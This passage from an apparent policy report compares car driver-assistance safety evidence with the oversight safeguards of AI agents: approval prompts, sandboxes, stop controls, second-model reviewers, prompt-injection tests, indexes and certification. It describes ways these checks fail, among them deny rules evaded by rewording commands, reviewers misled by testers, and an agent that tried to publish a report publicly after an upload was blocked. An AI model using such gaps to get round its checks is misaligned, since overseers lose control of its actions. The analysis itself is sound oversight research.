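Two years later, HLDI repeated the analysis with 2019 models included. IIHS reports that this time HLDI found no additional benefit from ProPILOT Assist. Automatic emergency braking and its warning system reduced property damage claims by 8%, and neither adaptive cruise control nor lane centering reduced them further.

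The results for BMW and Mini cars were similar. Emergency braking was associated with 13% fewer property damage claims, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding lane centering made no significant further difference. The gain from cruise control is uncertain, because BMWs with cruise control also had a more capable version of emergency braking.

Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of how a motorway feature affects crashes, because they do not show what type of road a crash happened on. Many claims are for low-speed bumps, including those in car parks, and these could hide any benefit on motorways.

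### The apparent benefit in Nissans

In *Convenience or safety system?*, IIHS researcher Cicchino (2024) looked for a benefit that might not have shown up in the claims data. She used police reports on the same Nissan and BMW models from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only rear-end crashes in which the car hit the one in front and crashes in which the car drifted out of its lane, because partial automation could plausibly prevent these types.

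Her main analysis covered motorways and similar roads. She then repeated it on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation. Below 37 mph (60 km/h), ProPILOT Assist's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system prevented crashes, its benefit should be much larger on motorways than on these slower roads.

The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the matching crash avoidance feature, either emergency braking or lane departure prevention. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

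| Cars and crash type | Motorways | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower (0% to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% lower (0% to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The Nissan benefit was at least as large on slow roads as on motorways, so Cicchino doubts that ProPILOT Assist caused it. Something else about these cars or their owners must account for much of the difference. Without the check on slow roads, she writes, it would have been easy to conclude that the system was reducing crashes.

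Better headlights are one explanation. Rogues of those years had headlights rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and IIHS says that cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have acceptable ones. The crash records fit this explanation. On motorways at night, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane departure crashes than those with lane departure prevention alone, a bigger gap than in daylight.

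Headlights probably explain only part of the difference. Even if every Rogue with ProPILOT Assist had acceptable headlights and every other Rogue had poor ones, the expected reduction in single-vehicle night crashes would be only about 15%. Headlights also matter less in rear-end crashes, because the car in front has its own lights. Cicchino suggests that people who paid extra for ProPILOT Assist may have driven differently, or on different roads.

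The same problem would affect a study of safeguard grades. People who buy a Lexus with Teammate may differ from people who buy a Tesla, and the cars differ in their headlights, brakes and much else. If the Lexus drivers crashed less, the safeguards would be only one possible reason.

### Why the studies could miss an effect

Neither HLDI nor Cicchino knew whether the automation was on when a car crashed. This matters because many owners rarely use it. In one study that Cicchino cites, drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. In another, drivers never used GM's Super Cruise in 28% of the vehicles that had it.

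Low use can hide harm as well as benefit. If drivers used the automation for a fifth of their motorway miles and were 50% more likely to crash while it was on, their overall motorway crash rate would rise by only 10%. The BMW result could not rule out a rise of that size, since its confidence interval extends to a 17% increase. The studies therefore don't prove that inattention under partial automation is harmless.

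Partial automation, or a safeguard on it, could also change the total number of crashes only slightly. Cicchino calculates that only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were of the relevant types and happened on interstate highways. If drivers used the automation for half of their travel on those roads, it could affect at most about 3% of all crashes. Emergency braking already prevents some of those crashes.

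Comparing overall crash rates is therefore unlikely to show whether the safeguards work. The safeguards can still matter, because crashes at motorway speeds can kill, and a driver who uses the automation every day faces more of the risk than these averages suggest.

Cicchino's results are also dated, because she studied early systems in cars that were five to 11 years old when she published. Her employer runs the safeguard ratings, so it benefits from the conclusion that partial automation needs safeguards. But she published a check that undermined her own most striking result, and other researchers who compared GM cars with and without Super Cruise also found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

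### The two BlueCruise crashes

Crash investigators can examine details that crash statistics leave out, including where the driver was looking. The NTSB did this in its March 2026 report on the two Ford Mustang Mach-E crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, which killed three people.

In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet (400 metres). At the Ford's speed, that gave the driver about 12 seconds to react. The cabin camera recorded where he looked for the last five:

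| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Infotainment screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Infotainment screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Infotainment screen | 1.0 second |
| Road, until the impact | 0.2 seconds |

A 0.2-second glance at the road can restart BlueCruise's countdown to an alert, so even the last of these glances was long enough to do so. During these five seconds, the system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

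In Philadelphia, the system had even higher confidence and was probably wrong for a different reason. The camera is on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, where the driver was probably holding her phone.

Because of these errors, a carmaker that used its own camera data to measure attention would have counted both drivers as attentive just before they crashed. A study of whether safeguards work therefore needs a measure of attention that does not come from the safeguard.

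### A high grade and a poor one

The crashes do not confirm BlueCruise's poor overall grade from IIHS. BlueCruise got that grade largely because it let drivers switch off emergency braking, which was on in both cars. Its driver monitoring failed in both crashes, although it had shared the best grade in its category.

In a separate rating, IIHS's *2021 Ford Mustang Mach-E* lists the car's front crash prevention, which includes emergency braking, as superior, the highest level. But at the time, IIHS tested emergency braking at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), and the Fords were travelling at over 70 mph (113 km/h). In Philadelphia, the sensors identified the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before the impact. The detection had a confidence score of zero on a scale from zero to five, and the car brakes by itself only at five.

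The Mach-E did well in a braking test and fairly well in a monitoring test, but neither test covered the conditions in which these people died. Buyers can learn little about other situations from a rating, even if it is accurate about everything it tests.

### How much can two crashes show?

The investigation proves that a driver can satisfy BlueCruise's monitoring without watching the road. One well-documented case is enough for that.

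But we cannot tell from two crashes how often the monitoring fails or how often its alerts prevent a crash. The investigation also did not compare crash rates, so it does not show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than systems with worse grades.

It is also uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented these crashes. In San Antonio, Euro NCAP's rule on repeated glances would probably have triggered a further alert, but the driver had already gone back to the screen after two alerts. Another alert might have worked if it had been more forceful or had come at the right moment.

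In Philadelphia, the driver's impairment and speed also played a part. The NTSB concluded that the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help if the driver had kept to the speed limit. A camera that recognised the phone might also have helped, but alerts are less effective for an impaired driver. Even the driver just ahead, who saw the stopped vehicles and swerved around them, then hit the barriers.

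Investigations like this one are most useful for finding out how safeguards fail. Estimating how many lives better safeguards would save requires data on far more crashes, and on driving without crashes.

### Gaps in US crash data

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the event. The rule covers crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The totals are a poor way to compare safeguards because they mostly depend on how carmakers find out about crashes.

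By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine carmakers had each reported fewer than ten. These figures alone don't show that Tesla's systems were 70 times as dangerous as Ford's.

Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically, and 83% of its reports came from these notifications. Ford also collects data from its cars wirelessly, but it did not design the system to find these crashes, and the data do not show whether the airbags went off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called.

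The car in Philadelphia had started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the impact, but the data that reached Ford did not show whether BlueCruise had been on. There must be other crashes that nobody posted about and the NTSB did not investigate. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses some of them.

Even when a carmaker knows about a crash, the details may be missing. US law does not require cars to record whether partial automation was on. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise computer saved no data about the crash, and investigators could not establish why. Without Ford's help, they could not have determined whether either car was using BlueCruise. The European Union, by contrast, requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash.

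The reports also can't be used to calculate crash rates, because NHTSA does not collect the number of miles driven with the automation on. A carmaker could have more crashes because its drivers use the system more. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require carmakers to report these miles. In 2026 the NTSB replaced that recommendation with one about recording more data in each car, which would help investigators understand individual crashes but does not mention miles. Another new recommendation would require cars to notify the manufacturer of a crash, but NHTSA could adopt both and still be unable to calculate a crash rate.

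### How many crashes would a study need?

Suppose these gaps were closed, and researchers could compare two groups of cars that had driven the same distance with the automation on. One group has weak safeguards, and the other has strong safeguards that reduce crashes by 20%. How many crashes would have to happen before the difference was clear?

If the weaker group is expected to have *n* crashes, the stronger group would be expected to have 0.8*n*, a difference of 0.2*n*. Crash counts vary by chance, and for rare, independent events the variance is about equal to the expected count. The variance of the difference is therefore about 1.8*n*, and its standard deviation is about √(1.8*n*).

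Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To achieve both, the expected difference has to be about 2.802 standard deviations (1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.842 for the 80% chance):

0.2*n* = 2.802 × √(1.8*n*)

Solving this gives *n* ≈ 353.3. Rounded up, the study needs about 354 crashes in the weaker group and 283 in the stronger one. The same method gives the numbers for other effects:

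| True reduction in crashes | Crashes needed, weaker safeguards | Crashes needed, stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 24 |
| 20% | 354 | 283 |
| 10% | 1,492 | 1,343 |

Existing data fall well short of this. Cicchino's study covered 17 states and up to ten years of records but included only 69 lane departure crashes on motorways by Rogues with ProPILOT Assist. Ford's 35 reports cover all of its models over four and a half years.

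A study needs far more crashes if researchers cannot tell when the automation was on. Suppose drivers use it for a fifth of their miles and crash equally often per mile with it on or off. A safeguard that prevents 20% of crashes while the automation is on would then reduce total crashes by only 4%. Detecting that reduction would take about 9,600 crashes in one group and 9,200 in the other. A reliable record of when the automation was on would cut the number of crashes needed by a factor of almost 30.

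Two problems would remain even with data on more crashes. The calculation assumes that the groups differ only in their safeguards, and the Nissan results show how easily that assumption fails. There are also too few well-graded systems to compare, since IIHS graded only three of 14 better than poor. With data on thousands of crashes, researchers might establish that Teammate has a lower crash rate than Autopilot, but to show that the grades predict crashes, they would need many systems at each grade, as they had with the side-crash ratings.

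Studies could get results faster by measuring events that are more common than crashes, such as hard braking. Cicchino mentions a study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. But less hard braking does not always mean safer driving, since a driver who fails to notice a stopped car does not brake at all.

Comparing crashes before and after a software update is a better test, because the safeguards can change while the cars and owners stay the same. HLDI tried this with the Tesla Model S and found that collision claims fell by 13% after updates that introduced Autopilot. But the updates also added other features, such as side-collision avoidance, and HLDI could not tell which cars had installed the updates. Tesla's recent loosening of its attention reminders could provide a cleaner test, if the company released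 crash and mileage figures for each software version.

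## What oversight safeguards do AI agents have, and who assesses them?

The leading AI agents of late 2026 have many limits on what they may do and several ways to hand a decision back to the user. But few check whether the user is paying attention, and some now let a second AI model approve most actions in the user's place. Several organisations document, certify or grade some aspect of agents, but none appears to publish grades based on tests of the agents' oversight safeguards, as IIHS does for cars.

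### Four agents compared

The four products in the table can act on websites or in office software. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can find appointments or update accounting records, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an extension that lets the Claude model operate the Chrome browser. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* covers a similar agent built into Chrome. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft calls a preview, sends email, schedules meetings and creates documents.

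| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Google auto browse | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the user is watching | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Main limit on scope | Separate browser; asks before visiting a new site | List of prohibited actions | Only sites and actions relevant to the task | Only what the user's account can reach |
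| Who approves actions by default | The user, if they are consequential | An automatic check, in the newer version | The user, for the plan and sensitive steps | The user, if they are sensitive |
| What the user must do in person | Sign in to websites | Make purchases, create accounts | Complete payments, accept terms, create accounts | Take control of some browser tasks |

### Watch mode

The closest equivalent to driver monitoring was watch mode, which OpenAI introduced in January 2025 with Operator, an early browser agent. On certain sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

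Two later products had a similar safeguard. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator, required supervision on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, paused to make sure the user was watching when it acted on certain sites, such as bank websites, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

Watch mode was cruder than a driver-facing camera in a car. An open page shows only that the user could be watching, so someone reading a phone next to the laptop might pass the check. But it required attention only where a mistake could be serious, so it was less of a nuisance than constant reminders would have been.

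Both products have since closed. OpenAI states that ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and it scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Atlas had been on the market for less than a year (The Next Web, *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026).

OpenAI now sends users of ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work, which includes a cloud browser. OpenAI's guide to this browser does not mention watch mode, and the browser is designed to work while the user is away. A user can start a task, close the computer and let ChatGPT continue until it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Users who prefer to follow each page can use a different browser in the ChatGPT desktop app.

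Watch mode was never common. Staufer and colleagues found it in five of the 30 agents they documented at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT agent and Atlas.

Google relies heavily on users to supervise its personal agent, Gemini Spark, but doesn't check that they do. Spark can declutter an inbox or carry out tasks on a schedule. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* calls active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk". But Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once, more than anyone could actively supervise. It can also start a scheduled task while the user is offline, and Google warns that the user may then be unable to stop an unintended action.

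Google also tells auto browse users that they are responsible for what it does, including unexpected purchases. Ford's manual gives drivers a similar responsibility, but Ford's cars are designed to detect when drivers neglect it.

Most agents help a person who is already watching. Cowork, for example, lists its steps as it works, although Microsoft says that the list omits some background operations. Chrome notifies users when auto browse needs them to complete a step, but this depends on the agent detecting that it needs help. If it misunderstands the task and doesn't detect the mistake, the user isn't notified.

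### Limits on what an agent can reach

Developers have put more work into scope restriction. One method is a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the effects of the agent's actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox by default. It can read files, and it can edit files and run commands in a chosen folder, but it needs approval to use the internet or change anything outside that folder.

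ChatGPT's cloud browser is also separate from the user's own browser, so it has no access to the user's open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins. Google's auto browse works in the user's Chrome and has access to every site where the user is signed in. Google says it restricts the agent to sites and actions relevant to the task, so this protection depends on judging relevance correctly.

Permission lists let users or their employers set the limits. By default, the cloud browser asks before it visits a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about suspicious ones, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. For some connected apps, a setting from OpenAI lets ChatGPT read information, but not make changes, without asking. The office worker with the overfull mailbox could use a setting like this to have the agent sort messages into a list before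 it moves any.

Employers can set stricter limits. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an administrator can block all websites by default and then add exceptions. Uploads and downloads have separate rules, so a company could let Codex read a supplier's website without letting it send files there. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies, and employees cannot override it by approving the action.

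Claude in Chrome may not make purchases, create accounts, trade shares or permanently delete emails and files for any user, even one who has turned off all approvals. Anthropic does not explain in its guide whether separate software enforces these prohibitions or whether it has only trained the model to respect them. This matters because a model can make a purchase by mistake despite its training, unless the browser extension blocks its access to the payment button.

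The same difference is clearer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a user tells it not to publish changes until they have reviewed them, an automatic check blocks attempts to publish. But the check takes that instruction from the record of the conversation, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Summer Yue gave the same explanation for the loss of her emails. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software stores outside the conversation and applies in every mode.

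Even a deny rule can fail to block a command, because it matches the command as written. In one optional configuration of Claude Code, the agent can write the command in a form that the rule does not match.

Spending needs limits too, but these four companies mostly control it through approvals, handovers or bans. OpenAI's cloud browser asks for confirmation before a payment, Google's auto browse may hand the final step to the user, and Claude in Chrome is not allowed to buy anything. Android Authority reported in May 2026 that Google was also preparing to let Spark make purchases through a new payments protocol, with users approving high-stakes actions. A spending cap would limit the loss even if users approved the wrong purchase.

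### Approval prompts and questions

Approval prompts vary in how much information they give the user. When Cowork is about to send an email, it shows the draft and the recipients. If the risk is medium or high, it adds a label saying so. The user can allow the action once, cancel it or choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. If several prompts are waiting, an "Approve All" button accepts them together.

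Microsoft tells users to review the details every time, but these shortcuts make it easy to skip this. Suppose Cowork has drafted six replies to clients and one contains a confidential price. "Approve All" sends all six, even if the user hasn't opened them. In a separate set of answers, Microsoft says Cowork never takes a sensitive action without explicit consent. This is true only if consent to one email can also cover later ones the user hasn't seen.

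Google's auto browse asks for approval at two stages. It first shows a plan, which the user can correct before the task starts. It then asks again before steps such as sending a message, submitting a form or opening a site with sensitive financial or health data. By reviewing the plan, the user can catch a misunderstanding before the agent has done anything that needs undoing.

These prompts are not guaranteed to appear. OpenAI says ChatGPT is "designed to" ask before consequential actions, and Google says its agent "aims to". Google lists completing a purchase without permission among the mistakes auto browse might make. A prompt can appear only if the model identifies the step as consequential.

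A stricter design ties the approval prompt to a tool instead of to the model's judgement. Microsoft (2026) was developing this in September for Copilot Studio, its software for building agents. Builders will be able to require human approval for a tool, such as one that sends email or processes payments. The agent will then pause whenever it tries to use that tool, regardless of its instructions.

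Agents can also ask questions when a request is unclear. Cowork offers the user a set of possible answers. If the user skips the question, Cowork continues with the information it has, so ignoring the question is as easy as answering it. Claude Code's automatic mode discourages the model from stopping to ask, although the model still asks when the user's request depends on it. This saves time, but a check for dangerous actions won't catch harmless work that the user didn't want.

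### Handing over and stopping

Some agents have separate safeguards for passwords. When ChatGPT's cloud browser reaches a sign-in page, it pauses, and after a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, the user is shown a secure form. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, so the model working on the task never receives them. Anthropic offers something similar on Macs through the password manager 1Password.

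These handovers protect the password better than they limit what the agent can do. Once the user signs in, the cloud browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. Someone who signs in to compare electricity tariffs on Monday could therefore have an agent acting in the same account on Thursday.

Google's auto browse also hands some decisions to the user. It may ask them to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The user must then do this themselves, which requires more involvement than pressing "approve".

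Some agents have more than one stop control, each with a different effect. Cowork has a soft pause, which lets the agent finish its current step, and a hard pause, which interrupts it immediately. In Chrome, the stop button in the side panel stops Gemini Spark from browsing but does not cancel its task. Google says Spark then works out how to continue, and may switch to a browser on a remote computer. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different stop button in Spark itself. A user alarmed by what the agent is doing may not remember which button does what.

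Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw an agent from use.

OpenAI can also stop an agent without involving the user. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a separate system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If the agent seems to have misread its instructions, the system can end the conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* adds that this applies to its Astra models in ChatGPT, in Codex and in other companies' software that uses them.

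This monitoring runs alongside the agent instead of holding each action back, so the damage may already be done by the time it reacts, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Coverage also depends on how another company has connected its software to the model. Some connections get only a warning, and one older type gets no monitoring of this kind.

The result somewhat resembles a lockout, since OpenAI provides no general way for other companies' software to resume a stopped conversation. But unlike a lockout, which responds to the driver's behaviour, OpenAI's system responds to what the agent does. The guides to the four products in the table describe no penalty for a user who approves everything without reading it.

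### Letting a second model approve

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that users tire of frequent approval prompts, approve them out of habit or switch them off. Both companies therefore offer a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and small-team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. Anthropic later extended the default to other plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In Claude Code, each action goes through these steps:

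1. The software applies the user's own rules, which may allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, it usually lets the agent read files or edit them in the project folder.
3. It sends almost everything else to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.

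After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When a program runs Claude Code with no user to ask, the blocked action does not happen, but the agent keeps working.

The classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion, sending secrets to outsiders and destroying files that existed before the session. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

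A user can override many of the blocks, but only with a specific instruction. For example, before Claude Code may "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch (the particular version of the project). This permission is much narrower than "Don't ask again" and normally covers only one action.

Anthropic also restricts what the classifier can see, to protect it from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the contents of pages or files the agent has read, so instructions hidden there cannot reach the classifier directly.

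OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, has a second model review an action only when the agent wants to leave its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely a person is then involved. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second model approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

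With manual approval, a person would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. OpenAI stresses that Auto-review changes only who reviews a request and gives the agent no new permissions. But the user no longer sees the 713 approved actions before they happen, so any mistake among them has to be caught by something else or discovered afterwards.

Google has also given Chrome a second model, which it calls a "user alignment critic", to vet the browsing agent's actions.

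### How reliable is the second model?

OpenAI tested Auto-review mainly on artificial cases, because real use at the company produced too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far, for example by weakening security settings. It also refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from three serious types of prompt injection. When Trębacz and colleagues included other types, such as those aimed at deleting or tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say most of the additional misses were not serious.

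These percentages measure how the reviewer handles dangerous requests, not how often users come to harm, which also depends on how often agents make such requests. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. The reviewer also does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox and is not meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, as an outside tester. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used a first set of successful attacks to improve its classifier, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

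A second company, Trajectory Labs, compared Claude Code with Codex. It set up 72 situations in which a hidden instruction was meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as leak data or commit fraud, and ran each one ten times. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Agent | No review of actions | Review by a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
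| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code did better in both columns, but this provides little evidence about its second model, the classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own and left almost no attacks for it to catch. In Codex, the reviewer cut successful attacks by about 69%, so the test shows more clearly that OpenAI's safeguard works, even though Codex did worse overall.

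Anthropic commissioned and published this comparison, which is a reason for caution. However, Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic and developed the attacks against an older Claude model, a choice that probably did not favour Claude. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review that might change the results.

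Despite these limits, the comparison is unusual because an outside organisation tested the same safeguard in two competing agents. It covers only one kind of attack, and a buyer cannot expect Anthropic to publish a comparison in which its own agent does worse.

### What the AI Agent Index records

The AI Agent Index covers many more products but does not grade them. Its researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, including approval requirements, ways to stop the agent and outside testing. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers. They also opened accounts and looked at the products where possible, but did not test how the agents behaved.

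The AI Agent Index found no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries, or 17%. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gave 198 in February 2026, but the Index's paper and website now both give 227.

The gaps are much larger for safety. The index has eight safety entries for each agent, and 135 of the 240 are empty. Only Claude Code has all eight filled in. Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI each have only one. Browser agents are missing 60% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat agents, even though browser agents give users less opportunity to intervene.

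Only ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system card, a document in which a developer explains how it tested a system and what risks it found. Other developers often relied on the card for the underlying model. That card is not enough to judge oversight safeguards, because two products can use the same model, one with a strict approval prompt and the other with none.

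The entries record only what is documented, so an agent may have a stop button that its entry omits, and a recorded safeguard may not work. If IIHS had rated cars this way, it would have recorded that BMW's system has a cabin camera without discovering that the system ignored a covered lens.

The index also goes out of date quickly. It describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, and by August 2026 OpenAI was closing two of the 30, including one of the four that had a system card.

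### How developers responded

Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% had responded at all by publication, and only four developers had provided substantive comments. The response was better for the previous edition, but that edition included more agents from university research groups, which tended to answer.

Most carmakers, by contrast, commented publicly on their IIHS grades. The comparison is not quite fair, because journalists asked carmakers about published grades, while the researchers asked AI developers to check facts before publication. But AI developers had little reason to reply, because the index gives no grades and an empty entry harms a company less than a headline calling its product "poor".

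Developers cooperate with assessors they choose. OpenAI and Anthropic run outside testing programmes, and 18 of the 30 agents in the index had a way for people to report security flaws. The developer usually decides what to do with the results. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information about third-party testing.

### Company grades and certificates

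The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades whole companies from A to F in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts reads public information and the companies' survey answers, then judges the companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling far more capable AI. The best grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+.

These grades draw on some test results for AI models, but the institute does not test approval prompts or stop buttons. A buyer also cannot tell from a single grade for OpenAI whether Codex has better safeguards than ChatGPT's cloud browser.

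Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a certificate for individual agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which also introduced the scale of five user roles. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work in a particular setting. Evaluators could find that level by measuring the least user help the agent needs to perform well enough. For instance, an agent that books the right flight only when a user checks each purchase might qualify for the approver level but not the observer level.

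Such a certificate, which is still only a proposal, would involve real testing of how much oversight an agent needs. It would not test whether people actually provide that oversight. The travel agent could earn its certificate with an attentive tester and then go to customers who approve every booking without looking.

Companies can already use AIUC-1, a certification standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance against losses caused by AI agents. Auditors examine a company's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The standard covers some scope restrictions, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, so it comes closer than the two indexes to testing oversight safeguards. It mainly assesses whether the agent and the company's controls are secure and reliable, not whether a user notices a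 mistake.

AIUC-1 is linked to insurance, as is IIHS, which insurers fund, and an insurer that underestimates an agent's risk will lose money. But companies choose whether to apply for an AIUC-1 certificate, whereas IIHS publishes poor grades without carmakers' consent. If an agent has no certificate, buyers can't tell whether it failed or its maker never applied.

### Standards and law

The United States is still developing standards for AI agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the government's standards institute, asked for public comments on the security of agents in January 2026 and announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. NIST is also looking at how an agent should prove whom it is acting for and what it is allowed to do. This work could make scope restrictions more consistent between products, but NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and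 NIST does not grade agents.

The European Union has gone further in Article 14 of its AI Act, which legally requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

The article applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that tidies a mailbox. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

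For most high-risk uses, the company that provides the system assesses its own compliance with Article 14 and keeps technical documents for the authorities. The article does not create a public test of oversight safeguards or set measurable limits, such as how many wrong actions a typical user must catch or how quickly a stop button must work.

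## Do people catch an AI agent's mistakes when asked to approve its actions?

People catch some of an agent's mistakes but let many through. Participants in four studies from 2026 missed or allowed between about a third and 86% of errors and unwanted actions, depending on the task and on how the agent presented its work. Developers' usage figures, which are quoted more often than these studies, measure how often people click "approve" but not how often they should have.

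### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex because they see so many of them, a problem often called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds automation bias and anchoring as reasons for weak oversight. Anchoring means that people are more likely to agree with an agent's choice if they see it before forming their own view.

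Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do nearly anything.

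Experienced users give the agent more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops.)

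Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also work longer per turn, giving the user more time to interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and another 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

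Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and does so more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval account for 11%. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they can't catch a mistake it makes confidently. Claude itself categorized the stops and interruptions, so the percentages are approximate.

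### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

If 98 of every 100 proposed actions are sound, a perfect reviewer accepts 98. Users who accept 97% of prompts may therefore be carefully reviewing the actions of a reliable agent. The AI reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99% of requests.

Two other rates say more about a reviewer:

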